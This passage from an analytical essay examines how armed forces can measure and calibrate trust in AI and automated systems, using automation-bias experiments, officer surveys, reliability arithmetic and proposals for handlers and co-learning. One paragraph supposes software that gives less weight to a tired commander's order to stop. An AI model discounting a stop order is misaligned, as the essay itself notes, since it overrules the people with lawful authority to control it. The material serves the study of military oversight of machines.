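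Yet narrow functions can combine into a sequence that no officer directs. Suppose a ship's jammer, while blocking an enemy radar, cuts the link to a friendly drone and masks its identification signal. The drone follows its rule for a lost link and flies home by the shortest route. The ship's air defence, in automatic mode, detects an unidentified object approaching fast and shoots it down. Each machine has done what its designers intended, and the sequence might take less than a minute. The same rules could kill the pilot of a crewed aircraft flying home with its radio jammed.

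A force can keep its air defence from shooting down its own returning drones by giving them a route that the air defence will not fire into. But someone has to foresee the conflict first, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten automatic functions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and testing each function by itself would find none of the conflicts between them. By 2035 the tactical level could be highly automated, with machines together determining many outcomes, even though no commander chose to put a machine in control.

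## Measuring whether trust in a machine is deserved

Asking people whether they trust a machine can be a poor way to learn how they use it, and it doesn't show whether the machine works. A sailor may distrust a ship's automatic air defence but leave it switched on because nobody aboard can react fast enough to replace it. A staff officer may praise a planning tool but redo all its work by hand.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

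Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will do what a person needs when that person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as firing when the machine recommends it. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and depends on how well it does a given job in given conditions. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people choose, but they have to test the machine to find out whether it is trustworthy.

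Much of the research starts from a model of trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. In their model, people judge another person's ability, benevolence and integrity, and some people are more trusting to begin with. Whether they take a risk depends on how large it seems, and the result affects how they judge that person next time. A commander could therefore trust a subordinate and still not rely on them for a task where failure would be disastrous.

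John Lee and Katrina See applied similar ideas to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They argued that people form expectations from a machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Trust then guides reliance but does not determine it, since workload and time pressure matter too. Lee and See considered whether trust was calibrated, how finely it followed differences in capability, and whether it attached to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. An officer who relies on an image-recognition model in open fields but checks it along a mangrove coast does better by these measures than one who trusts it moderately everywhere.

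Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it. Annette Baier pointed out that we feel betrayed when a person breaks our trust, but only disappointed when a thing we relied on fails. A machine has no goodwill and makes no promises, so it can neither honour nor betray trust. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) acknowledge this objection and cite a stronger one from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. She argues that nobody needs to trust AI, because engineers can design it for accountability and people can answer for its failures.

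Balis and O'Neill still use the word "trust" for AI, but they narrow it to mean having certain expectations of its performance without assuming that it has a motive. This definition is convenient but doesn't rebut the objectors, who use "reliance" for expectations that don't assume goodwill.

The narrow definition also leaves out moral trust, which is important in war. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) uses Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether someone is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. Wood describes a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but ignores any civilians nearby, and another that strikes less reliably because its safeguards sometimes make it hold back. He argues that it makes no sense to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness.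 Trustworthiness also depends on the mission, so peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy while a unit fighting an equal enemy might find the same drone very trustworthy.

Wood is right that a single score would hide the difference, but testers can still measure much of what he counts as moral, such as how often each system holds fire when civilians are close. Testing the machine can't reveal sincerity, because sincerity is a trait of the people who built the system and chose to use it.

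Balis and O'Neill argue that users need to trust a machine's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, as well as the organisation around it, which they consider the hardest of these. An accurate targeting model can still recommend striking an empty field if headquarters gives it yesterday's positions.

### When advice is worth checking

A machine's advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it.

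| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

These labels are imprecise when applied to single decisions. An operator who always follows a machine that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes follow a wrong recommendation. That isn't necessarily over-reliance, because checking every time might do more harm than the occasional error.

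A simple rule compares the two costs. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, L the loss if it is wrong and someone acts on it, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. The operator should check when:

(1 − p) × L > c

If L is 100 and c is 2, following advice with p = 0.97 without checking has an expected loss of 3, which is more than c, so the operator should check it. With p = 0.99 the expected loss is 1, so the operator should follow the advice without checking. The threshold is p = 0.98. Few people would notice the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 in daily use, but it changes whether the operator should check.

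The rule assumes that the operator knows p for the case at hand, but they may know only an average. If one day in ten is cloudy, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time overall might be right 99.9 per cent of the time in clear weather and 91 per cent under cloud. An operator who went by the average would never check. Under cloud, however, the loss from checking is 2, while the expected loss from not checking is 9.

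Another assumption is that checks catch every error and never create one. If checks catch only half the errors, a check at p = 0.97 prevents an expected loss of 1.5 and is no longer worth the 2 it takes. Operators may also reject good advice after checking it. If they did so in 2 per cent of checks, and this did as much harm as following bad advice, checking would add an expected loss of almost 2.

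L and c must also be comparable, and in combat the main drawback of checking is often the delay. For the ship under missile attack described earlier, a 15-second check raised the missile's chance of getting through from 9 to 30 per cent. If the commander considers shooting down a friendly aircraft exactly as bad as a hit on the ship, the check is worthwhile only if the object is less than roughly 80 per cent likely to be a missile. If it might be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the commander would presumably want a check even when much more confident that it was a missile. Someone with command authority has to decide how to weigh those losses before the object appears on the radar.

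### What a clean record can prove

To apply the rule, a force needs an estimate of p, and the best evidence is usually a record of trials. If a system's true failure rate is f, the chance that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−fn</sup> when f is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when fn reaches about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

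It takes 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, or about 4,700 trials if the system fails once. An operator who should stop checking only above p = 0.98 needs about 150 trials without a failure.

The approximation doesn't work for very short records, which need an exact calculation. One success, such as the Ghost Bat's first live missile shot, rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Boeing's engineers presumably also had simulations and component tests, but the shot itself adds very little to an estimate of reliability.

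Trials count only if they are independent. Three thousand consecutive video frames of the same truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The bound also holds only under the tested conditions, and an enemy will look for other conditions that make the machine fail. Even a test programme that samples the expected conditions fairly may therefore underestimate the failure rate in war.

Software updates make such a record harder to build. If the Australian Army issued a new version every 72 hours, the slowest pace West and colleagues would accept for an update, testers would need about 42 clean trials an hour, day and night, to support the one-in-1,000 claim for each version before the next arrived. A computer can run simulated trials much faster, but the result then depends on how well the simulation reproduces a battlefield. Testers could reuse some old evidence if they showed that an update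 had left a function unchanged.

### The West Point experiment

People can misuse a machine that has passed all its tests. Kahn and colleagues looked for such misuse among military cadets, and call their results the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The director of a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets to take the survey, and 236 completed it in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

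Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten real rounds, in which some of the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was right.

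| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| General trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested (text) | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing (text) | 4.6% | 11.4% |
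| Automation bias, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias, as an estimated share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two groups had almost the same general trust in AI but relied on advice to very different degrees, so the overall questionnaire score would not have revealed the main result. Answers to some individual questions reflected the difference better. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Those who disagreed were the larger group among cadets, by 7 points, even though cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and see benefits in it.

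The switching rates in Kahn and colleagues' text are about half those in their tables, and they don't explain why. The tables cover only rounds with advice, but that cannot fully explain the difference. Adding the rounds without advice, and assuming nobody switched in them, would lower the tables' figures only to about 12 per cent for cadets and 20 per cent for the public. The tables are the better guide to the actual level, because they include the number of rounds and the rate in the full nine-country survey was also 23 per cent. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures, by 39 per cent in the tables and 44 per cent in the text. The rates for different kinds of adviser come from the text, so they are useful for comparing advisers but not as absolute levels.

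Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The public responded almost equally to all the advisers. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' pattern as a sign of better calibration. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so advisers described as well tested were no more reliable than those described as still in testing. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is a good habit in a real headquarters only if such claims are true.

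Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent. These estimates take account of age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. They are fairer than the 3.9 per cent of all easier rounds in which cadets followed wrong advice, because that figure includes rounds with right advice, where nobody could make this error.

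The figures for algorithm aversion, almost half of all rounds in both groups, probably overstate how often participants rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues counted aversion when the advice was right and the participant did not switch. Their totals suggest that this included people whose first answer was already right. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds had AI advice, which comes to about 519 rounds. The analysis used 516, so it cannot have left out many rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms.

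Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. A rough adjustment for how often each group needed correcting suggests that cadets were more willing. Suppose each group receives right advice in 100 rounds. If practice scores are a guide, cadets need correcting in 23 of them and the public in 48. Assuming that half of all advice was right, the published figures imply that cadets switched to the right answer about 11 times and the public about 10 times. Cadets would then have accepted nearly half of the useful corrections, and the public about a fifth. These numbers could be well off because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they give reason to doubt that the groups were equally averse to good advice.

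Why the cadets did better is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and West Point's teaching about AI as explanations, but did not test either. Cadets had a stronger background in AI, but this had no significant effect on automation bias after controlling for attendance at West Point. The academy also selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, so the participants may have been unusually careful to begin with.

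There are other reasons for caution. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because recognising the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to follow an AI's advice could have changed in that time. The cadets were also students, with an average age of just under 23, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Seven seconds at a computer creates some pressure, but far less than an incoming missile would. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which someone misses a threat because the machine gave no warning.

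### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

The 702 members of the public came from a much larger experiment with the same task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Australia, the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to be overconfident in it, and people with a lot to judge it better.

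The results had roughly that shape. Horowitz and Kahn estimated a 20 per cent chance that people with the least AI background would switch their answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. The finding is weakest at the top of the scale, where there were few people. Only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions entirely correctly.

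Switching also measures reliance without showing whether it was justified. Someone who rarely switches may be good at recognising bad advice or may be stubborn. Accuracy in deciding whether to accept the AI's corrections is a better sign of calibration. Among participants who had done worst in practice, this accuracy rose with their AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

Skill at the task also affected how often participants switched their answers on an AI's advice. Those who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The perfect scorers also switched more often for a well-tested AI (about 20 per cent of the time) than for one still in testing (16 per cent). This fits the checking rule, since a person who can do the task unaided can check advice with less effort. It also suggests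 that checking will take more effort over time in a force whose operators stop practising by hand.

Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people as they learned. If individuals move along the same curve, a brief introductory course on AI could make them more inclined to follow a machine's advice, whether or not it was good. A force would need to test its users after such a course to find out.

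### What officers trust

Senior officers will have more influence than cadets over which machines a force adopts. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the United States will choose future generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He reports nearly 100 high-quality responses in *Trust but verify*, his summary of the results for the Modern War Institute.

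Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions. The scenario concerns military technology in use against an enemy, so the study is at least as relevant to the lower levels of war, although Lushenko presents it as a study of strategic decision-making. The table gives average trust after he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

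| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision, the lowest level offered | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia had adopted it too.

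The officers' trust rose with precision, as calibrated trust should. But they trusted fully autonomous systems less, even though the descriptions stated precision separately. This could be algorithm aversion, a sensible allowance for failures that a precision figure leaves out, or a moral view that people should make such decisions. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this means no test result would be enough for that officer to trust AI fully.

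Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition combines an attitude with behaviour, but his survey could measure only the attitude because respondents did not have to use any technology. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust. A commander's approval is therefore weak evidence that the commander trusts a machine, and even weaker evidence that the trust is deserved.

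In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. According to Modern War Institute, these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This result may be consistent with the caution of the West Point cadets, because Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians of the same age, while Lushenko compared them with much older officers. Cadets could well be more careful than their civilian peers but less careful than senior officers.

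An imaginary weapon has no real failure rate, so neither of Lushenko's surveys can show whether trust was deserved. Air Combat Evolution, an American programme described by Balis and O'Neill, is closer to real use and has explored ways to measure pilots' trust in AI objectively during dogfights. A force could also adapt the West Point method to its own crews and software. It would record each operator's first judgement, show them the machine's advice with some known errors added, and note which errors they caught under each type of condition.

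Getting precise results would be difficult. The West Point cadets received wrong AI advice in roughly 250 of the easier rounds, and the estimate of how often they followed it still ranged from 4 to 12 per cent. With a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, a crew would have to make about 25,000 ordinary decisions to encounter 250 errors. Organisers could add errors more often, but this might change the crew's behaviour. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that caught most of the errors in an exercise with added errors might therefore miss a much larger share with a machine that almost never fails.

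## Building trust between commanders and force elements

A force that measures how its crews use a machine may find that they follow it too readily or not often enough. Many of the remedies armed forces propose adapt methods they already use to build trust between people. Australian Defence Force doctrine describes mutual trust as resulting from shared confidence in each member's reliability and competence. People take anywhere from hours to years to build this trust, and can lose it in minutes.

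### How trust grows between people

Under the doctrine, commanders continually assess their subordinates' competence to decide how much freedom to give them. Much of the evidence comes from repetitive, realistic and demanding training. Machines suit this kind of assessment well because they can repeat an exercise a thousand times without tiring. But a machine's record supports narrower conclusions than a person's. Software that finds its way through a flooded valley at night may still fail in snow, whereas a lieutenant who brings a platoon through the same valley will probably cope with a blocked mountain road, because calmness and common sense carry over to the new problem.

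Commanders also need everyone to understand the problem, the surroundings, the purpose and the risks, so they have to make it easy for people to admit confusion or doubt. A machine can report low confidence, and the backbrief described earlier can reveal that it has misinterpreted an order. Getting it to raise doubts about things outside its task is harder. A corporal may mention that the market is oddly empty this morning, but software will do so only if its training has linked empty markets with danger and its designers have allowed it to interrupt.

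Subordinates use their initiative only if they believe their commander will support them when something goes wrong. Australian Defence Force commanders are therefore supposed to treat a mistake made in good faith as a chance to learn. In return, commanders need assurance that the subordinate acted ethically. During training, they may even let a subordinate carry out a plan that is too risky, with safety precautions, and discuss it afterwards.

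A commander's promise of support can make subordinates bolder by easing their fear of punishment. It has no such effect on a machine, which has no fear of punishment and takes as much risk as its engineers decide. The promise still matters to the people who work with the machine. If a commander punishes an operator whenever the machine errs, the operator may switch it off, or follow its advice every time to have an excuse.

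Commanders still need to check on people they trust. The doctrine sums up the commander's job as "set, follow, check, support and adapt". Machines are easier to check in one respect, because they can record everything they do and there is no risk of offending them, whereas too many checks on people suggest distrust. However, a commander who visits a tired company can sense its fear and fatigue, while a drone with a faulty sensor may look exactly like a working one.

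The Australian Defence Force's 2019 concept calls for training in which humans and machines can "engender trust in one another". For a machine, trusting an operator could mean recording how often that person's reports proved right and weighing new ones accordingly. This would be useful for reports of enemy sightings but dangerous for orders, because software that gave less weight to a tired commander's order to stop would be overruling the person with lawful authority.

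### Who relies on whom

A commander can most easily check how a machine carries out a decision when the machine's job is narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, the general then in charge of the US Air Force's command and battle-management programmes, recommended starting with such jobs. He argued that people would still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and could second-guess the system. This advice is sound for planning software but helps less with jamming an enemy radar that changes frequency every few milliseconds, where the commander has to rely on evidence that testers gathered beforehand.

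Units that receive an order drafted by software may not trust the software's reasons for it. Suppose an order sends a platoon across a river by a ford, and the lieutenant wonders why it avoids the bridge. A staff officer could explain that the enemy has mined the bridge. Software could offer a reason too, but Wood points out that an explanation helps only if the user trusts both the system and the explanation. He argues that a misleading explanation may damage trust more than having none. An officer could check every order and put their name on it, so that the unit had someone to question, but this would use up some of the time the software had saved.

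Soldiers working beside a machine mainly need to predict what it will do, as the earlier cases of drones and aircraft showed. They may also become fond of it, and this fondness can be mistaken for trust. Wood cites a 2009 report about a bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully brought in a robot for repair and asked whether the workshop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. The soldiers' attachment is not evidence of how well the robots worked, and it led one of them to risk his life for a machine meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

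### Four links that the top never sees

The paragraph containing the 2035 forecast also calls for significant trust between the highest level of command and the lowest level of control. People at the top seldom deal with the machines at the bottom. In a hypothetical strike, one program identifies a missile launcher in a satellite image and a second drafts the order. A machine controller then assigns a drone, and the drone's guidance software finds the launcher. If each link is right 95 per cent of the time, all four must be right for the strike to succeed, and their errors are independent, the chance of success is:

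0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

A minister who hears that each of a system's four parts is 95 per cent accurate may not realise that nearly one strike in five will go wrong. For the whole system to be 95 per cent accurate, each part would have to be right about 98.7 per cent of the time.

The calculation fails if several levels use the same model, because a decoy that fools it at one level will probably fool it at the others. Shared errors can nonetheless raise the average success rate. If all four links always erred together, the chain would succeed 95 per cent of the time instead of 81 per cent.

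But the force would lose its safeguards. The drone is meant to catch mistakes in the satellite analysis by breaking off when it doesn't recognise a launcher. If the two systems' errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong target about once in 400 cases. If they shared a model, this could happen once in 20. Wood warns that a fault in a networked AI system can spread across many machines, whereas a dog's mistake affects only that dog. One new decoy could therefore make all of a night's strikes fail at once.

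Using different models at different levels would reduce the danger, though models trained on the same pictures may make the same mistakes. Commanders could also test the whole chain at once. By the 3/n rule explained earlier, about 60 complete runs without a failure would support the claim that the chain fails at most 5 per cent of the time. The runs must be independent of one another, even if the links within each run are not.

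### Comfort and calibration

Training can make people more comfortable with a machine without making them better at judging when its advice is right. A force could check for this by giving crews a mixture of right and wrong advice before and after a course, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 30% |
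| After a course that only makes the crew comfortable | 90% | 50% |
| After a course that improves their judgement | 80% | 10% |

Either course would probably raise the crew's score on a trust questionnaire. The comforting one has some value. If the machine is right 95 times in 100, the crew will accept 19 more good recommendations for each additional bad one. That may be acceptable when the machine sorts supply requests, but when it identifies aircraft, the additional bad recommendation could kill a friendly pilot.

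### Exercises in which the links fail

The Australian Defence Force's 2019 concept calls for exercises that involve the whole command structure, from the Chief of the Defence Force to individual units. Organisers would cut communications at several levels of severity until agile control stopped working. For example, they might disconnect the operations centre in the morning, jam the satellites at noon and leave each ship with only its own sensors by evening. Crews would find out who took over, what the machines did without instructions and how long the force remained useful.

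These exercises were also meant to change habits. By 2019 the Australian Defence Force had favoured centralised control for two decades, which the paper attributed to low-intensity operations and a low appetite for risk. Officers who have always been able to call headquarters have had little practice relying on anyone else's judgement, human or machine.

Realistic command training may take time that units need for their own tactical practice, so planners would have to spread both over a cycle of exercises. Foreign partners might also mistake a deliberate loss of communications for incompetence. The proposed remedy is to make that loss a clear objective of the exercise, to protect the force's reputation.

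These are requirements, with no results on how well crews' trust matches the machines' reliability. The exercises' effect on that match would depend on what the organisers made go wrong. If they cut the links and the machines performed well each time, crews would learn that the machines work without links and become more comfortable with them, perhaps with good reason, but would get no practice in recognising a failure. Organisers would also need to feed the machines false positions or unfamiliar targets, and show the crews afterwards which errors they had missed.

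### A range for command systems

The concept also calls for a test range, where the force could attack its own communications and computers without disturbing current operations. A range would allow enough repetition, because sixty complete runs of the chain described above could fit into a few weeks there but would take 30 years at two large exercises a year.

Live crews could not practise every case, even on a range. For example, if a mission layer has eight units, any of which can be lost, and any survivor can control the rest, there are 1,024 combinations of survivors and controller. Trying one a day would take almost three years. The drafters accepted that the force could not exercise every variation, and wanted a wargaming system in which AI would help examine many more scenarios in a short time. The idea has support in the United States. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does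 Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction that AI would transform military wargames.

Simulated wargames can find weaknesses in a plan or a machine controller, but they help people judge how much to trust the machine only if people play some of the games and see the results. If the software that plays the enemy was trained on the same data as the software that controls the ships, both may miss a tactic that a human opponent would try early on.

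### Trainers and handlers

The 2019 concept requires specialists to keep retraining the algorithms. This improves the machine but does not by itself improve an operator's judgement. However, the specialists also know which cases the machine gets wrong. An operator who has seen a hundred of those cases should have a better idea of when to check the machine than one who has read only that it passed its tests.

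Wood wants to combine the two jobs. He argues that people should treat an opaque AI system as a handler treats a military dog. A handler does not know exactly why the dog behaves as it does, but has worked with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave. Wood thinks familiarity matters more than transparency, so nobody should expect to buy a trained AI system, or a trained dog, and use it well straight away.

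The pairing would begin while engineers were still training the system. Handlers would learn what data it used and which mistakes it made, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions allowed its use and could halt a strike they thought too dangerous. After a mission, they would help the technicians find faults and have some say in retraining. Wood also sees value in their "gut feelings" when there is no time to study data or explanations.

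Trying to break the machine is the most promising part of this approach for calibrating trust. A handler whose system fails once in 1,000 decisions may wait months to see an error, but could see dozens in an afternoon of deliberately trying to trick it. The case for relying on gut feelings is weaker. Wood offers a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and concedes in a note that familiarity with a pet does not translate directly into predicting its behaviour. Owners can often tell that something is "off", but some technical knowledge is also needed. People have also had thousands of years to learn the signs of a nervous dog, whereas an image-recognition model may label a school bus as a missile launcher with no outward change.

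The number of aircraft planned is another difficulty. The US Air Force wants at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032 and another 500 cheaper uncrewed aircraft, according to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*. Giving each aircraft its own handler would require a thousand specialists, many of whom would need to be involved before the aircraft entered service.

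Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program instead of an aircraft, and loading the program into an aircraft before a mission. Handlers would keep their partner if the aircraft were lost, so they would be more willing to sacrifice the aircraft. But if 500 aircraft run the same program, 500 handlers cannot each decide how to retrain it. If each handler retrains a separate copy, the aircraft will gradually start to behave differently from one another, and other pilots will no longer know what to expect from them. A workable compromise might be to assign a small group of handlers to each software version and have them teach everyone else its weaknesses.

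### Co-learning

Co-learning goes further, because the person and the machine both adapt through continual feedback. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a simulation of the process. It tracks the person's expertise, trust and workload, the machine's competence and authority, and how closely the two agree about the situation. The machine's authority changes at this rate:

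0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so the rate is +0.18 and the machine gains authority.

In one hypothetical case, planners want to disable a coastal city's air defences with a cyberattack that could also cut hospital data links. A person and an AI system spend an hour judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both learn during the first half hour, and the person gives the machine more authority. Trust then collapses too fast for the oversight rules to reduce that authority gradually, so the machine loses its authority abruptly. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the period, which means the planners should delay, abandon or redesign the attack.

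Maathuis and Cools take the result as a sign that their model is effective and useful. However, they chose the values themselves and no human subjects took part, so the result is not evidence that co-learning improves anyone's judgement. The published equations also raise doubts. With uncertainty fixed at 0.35, the formula above cannot reduce the machine's authority while shared awareness stays at or above its starting value, even if trust falls to zero. The sudden loss must therefore come from falling awareness or from one of the model's other safety rules. One term in the workload equation, as printed, makes a person's burden grow faster when the machine takes over more of the work, although Maathuis and Cools describe that term as the relief autonomy provides.

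An experiment they cite provides better evidence. Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) had people work with a robot on urban search and rescue. Structured co-learning improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. A force should therefore test whether its crews make better decisions after such training, as well as whether they can describe the machine more accurately.

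### Updates that change a machine's habits

Crews learn when to check a machine by learning where it makes mistakes. An update can make that knowledge useless, even if it makes the machine more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a recognition model makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, 30 of them in rain. Its crew has learned to check every decision made in rain and catches those 30 errors, so ten get through. A new version makes only 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, nearly all at dusk and none in rain. The crew still checks only in rain, so all 30 errors get through, three times as many as before.

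A notice that accuracy has risen from 96 to 97 per cent would make matters worse by encouraging the crew to relax. Running both versions on the same stored cases and showing the crew where the versions disagree would be more useful. In this example they would disagree on between 50 and 70 cases out of 1,000, few enough for an operator to study in an afternoon. This comparison will miss any new weakness that the stored cases do not test, so crews should also check the system's answers more often for a while after each update.

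### Rotation and secrecy

Staff rotation also removes this knowledge, because the people who have it leave. If postings last two years and people arrive at a steady rate, the average crew member has worked with the crew's machines for one year. With a new software version every 90 days, that person has worked with about four versions. A newcomer has worked with none and has to rely on a label such as "well tested". The West Point cadets described earlier also relied on such labels, which in their experiment were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

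Lasting pairings would slow this loss, but career moves and casualties will end some of them. A unit could keep a library of its machines' worst mistakes and have every new arrival work through it before taking over a shift. Having the old and new operators overlap for a few weeks would help pass on whatever the library left out.

Secrecy makes these remedies harder. An enemy who knew that a model failed at dusk would attack at dusk, so a force has good reason to classify the information its own crews need most. Crews given only an overall accuracy figure can't tell when to check the model, but an instruction telling every ship to be careful at dusk would reveal the weakness to anyone who obtained a copy. Crews could instead experience the failures in practice on a secure range, so that written details need not go to every unit, although people could still talk about what they saw.

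### Allies with other systems

Australia expects to fight in coalitions, which complicates each of these problems. The Australian Defence Force's 2019 concept covers two situations. If another country leads and uses a different system of command, Australian units may not be able to use agile control fully. A statement of "National Intent" could specify which kinds of cooperation with partners they should accept. If Australia leads, partners' commanders may have to join the control layer. Otherwise an allied ship might need permission from a distant headquarters to cooperate with the frigate beside it.

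The concept also warns that people may have to respond to a partner "(or machine)" that works under a different approach to command, which they will need to understand. Suppose an American machine controller directs an Australian frigate to turn away from a transport it has been protecting. The captain may know the American admiral well, but not the software's test record, which the United States may have classified. The captain's trust would depend on the admiral's word, the national instructions and whatever the crew had learned in joint exercises. Lessons from an exercise a few months earlier could be out of date if the Americans had since updated the controller.

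Partners could also mean different things by "trusted". A commentary in War on the Rocks describes competing definitions even within the Pentagon. It argues that lawyers and compliance officers would base trust on explainability, assurance that a person is in the loop, and technical compatibility with allies, and that this would do more to ensure someone could be blamed than to help American forces win wars. The criticism has some merit, since an explainable system may still perform badly. But a frigate captain in a coalition has practical reasons to care about compatibility and about who is accountable for an order.

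### Doctrine, training and permissions in the US Air Force

The new doctrine, training and permissions in Tucker's report are meant to make people comfortable with AI agents. Cropsey set a more ambitious goal at the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) panel *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, where he described his vision for the next five years as "high trust human machine teams". High trust is desirable only if the machines prove trustworthy, and competition may not leave much time to find out whether they do. Experts quoted in Barrett's *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026) want the military to prepare for fast and reckless enemy agents that may not operate under the same oversight.

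The research institute RAND recommends short courses in AI, data and cyber operations, offered when officers and warrant officers need them and leading to certificates that build on one another. Military Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) reports that RAND found a lack of assessments of such certificates in military and government organisations, and therefore advised pilot programmes and checks on outcomes before any wider use. These checks would be most informative if they measured how trainees handled right and wrong advice, because a certificate shows only that someone finished a course.

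The Department of the Air Force's workforce plan aims to give everyone a baseline knowledge of AI (Collins, 2026, *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force*). This could backfire if the baseline is too low. In the nine-country experiment described earlier, people with a little background in AI were more inclined to switch to the AI's answer than people with the least or the most. The plan would also let specialists be promoted without becoming managers, which should help the force keep people who know its systems' weaknesses. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* likewise argues that success will depend on how well the service embeds, empowers and retains such people.

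Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the service's equipment, has a more detailed plan. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that the command will spend about six months listing its data, skills and uses of AI, then set up a governing board before it begins certification and mentoring. The command's documents also call for measuring how trustworthy its data and models are. This order is sensible because instructors cannot teach people when to rely on a system until someone has recorded what it does and how well.

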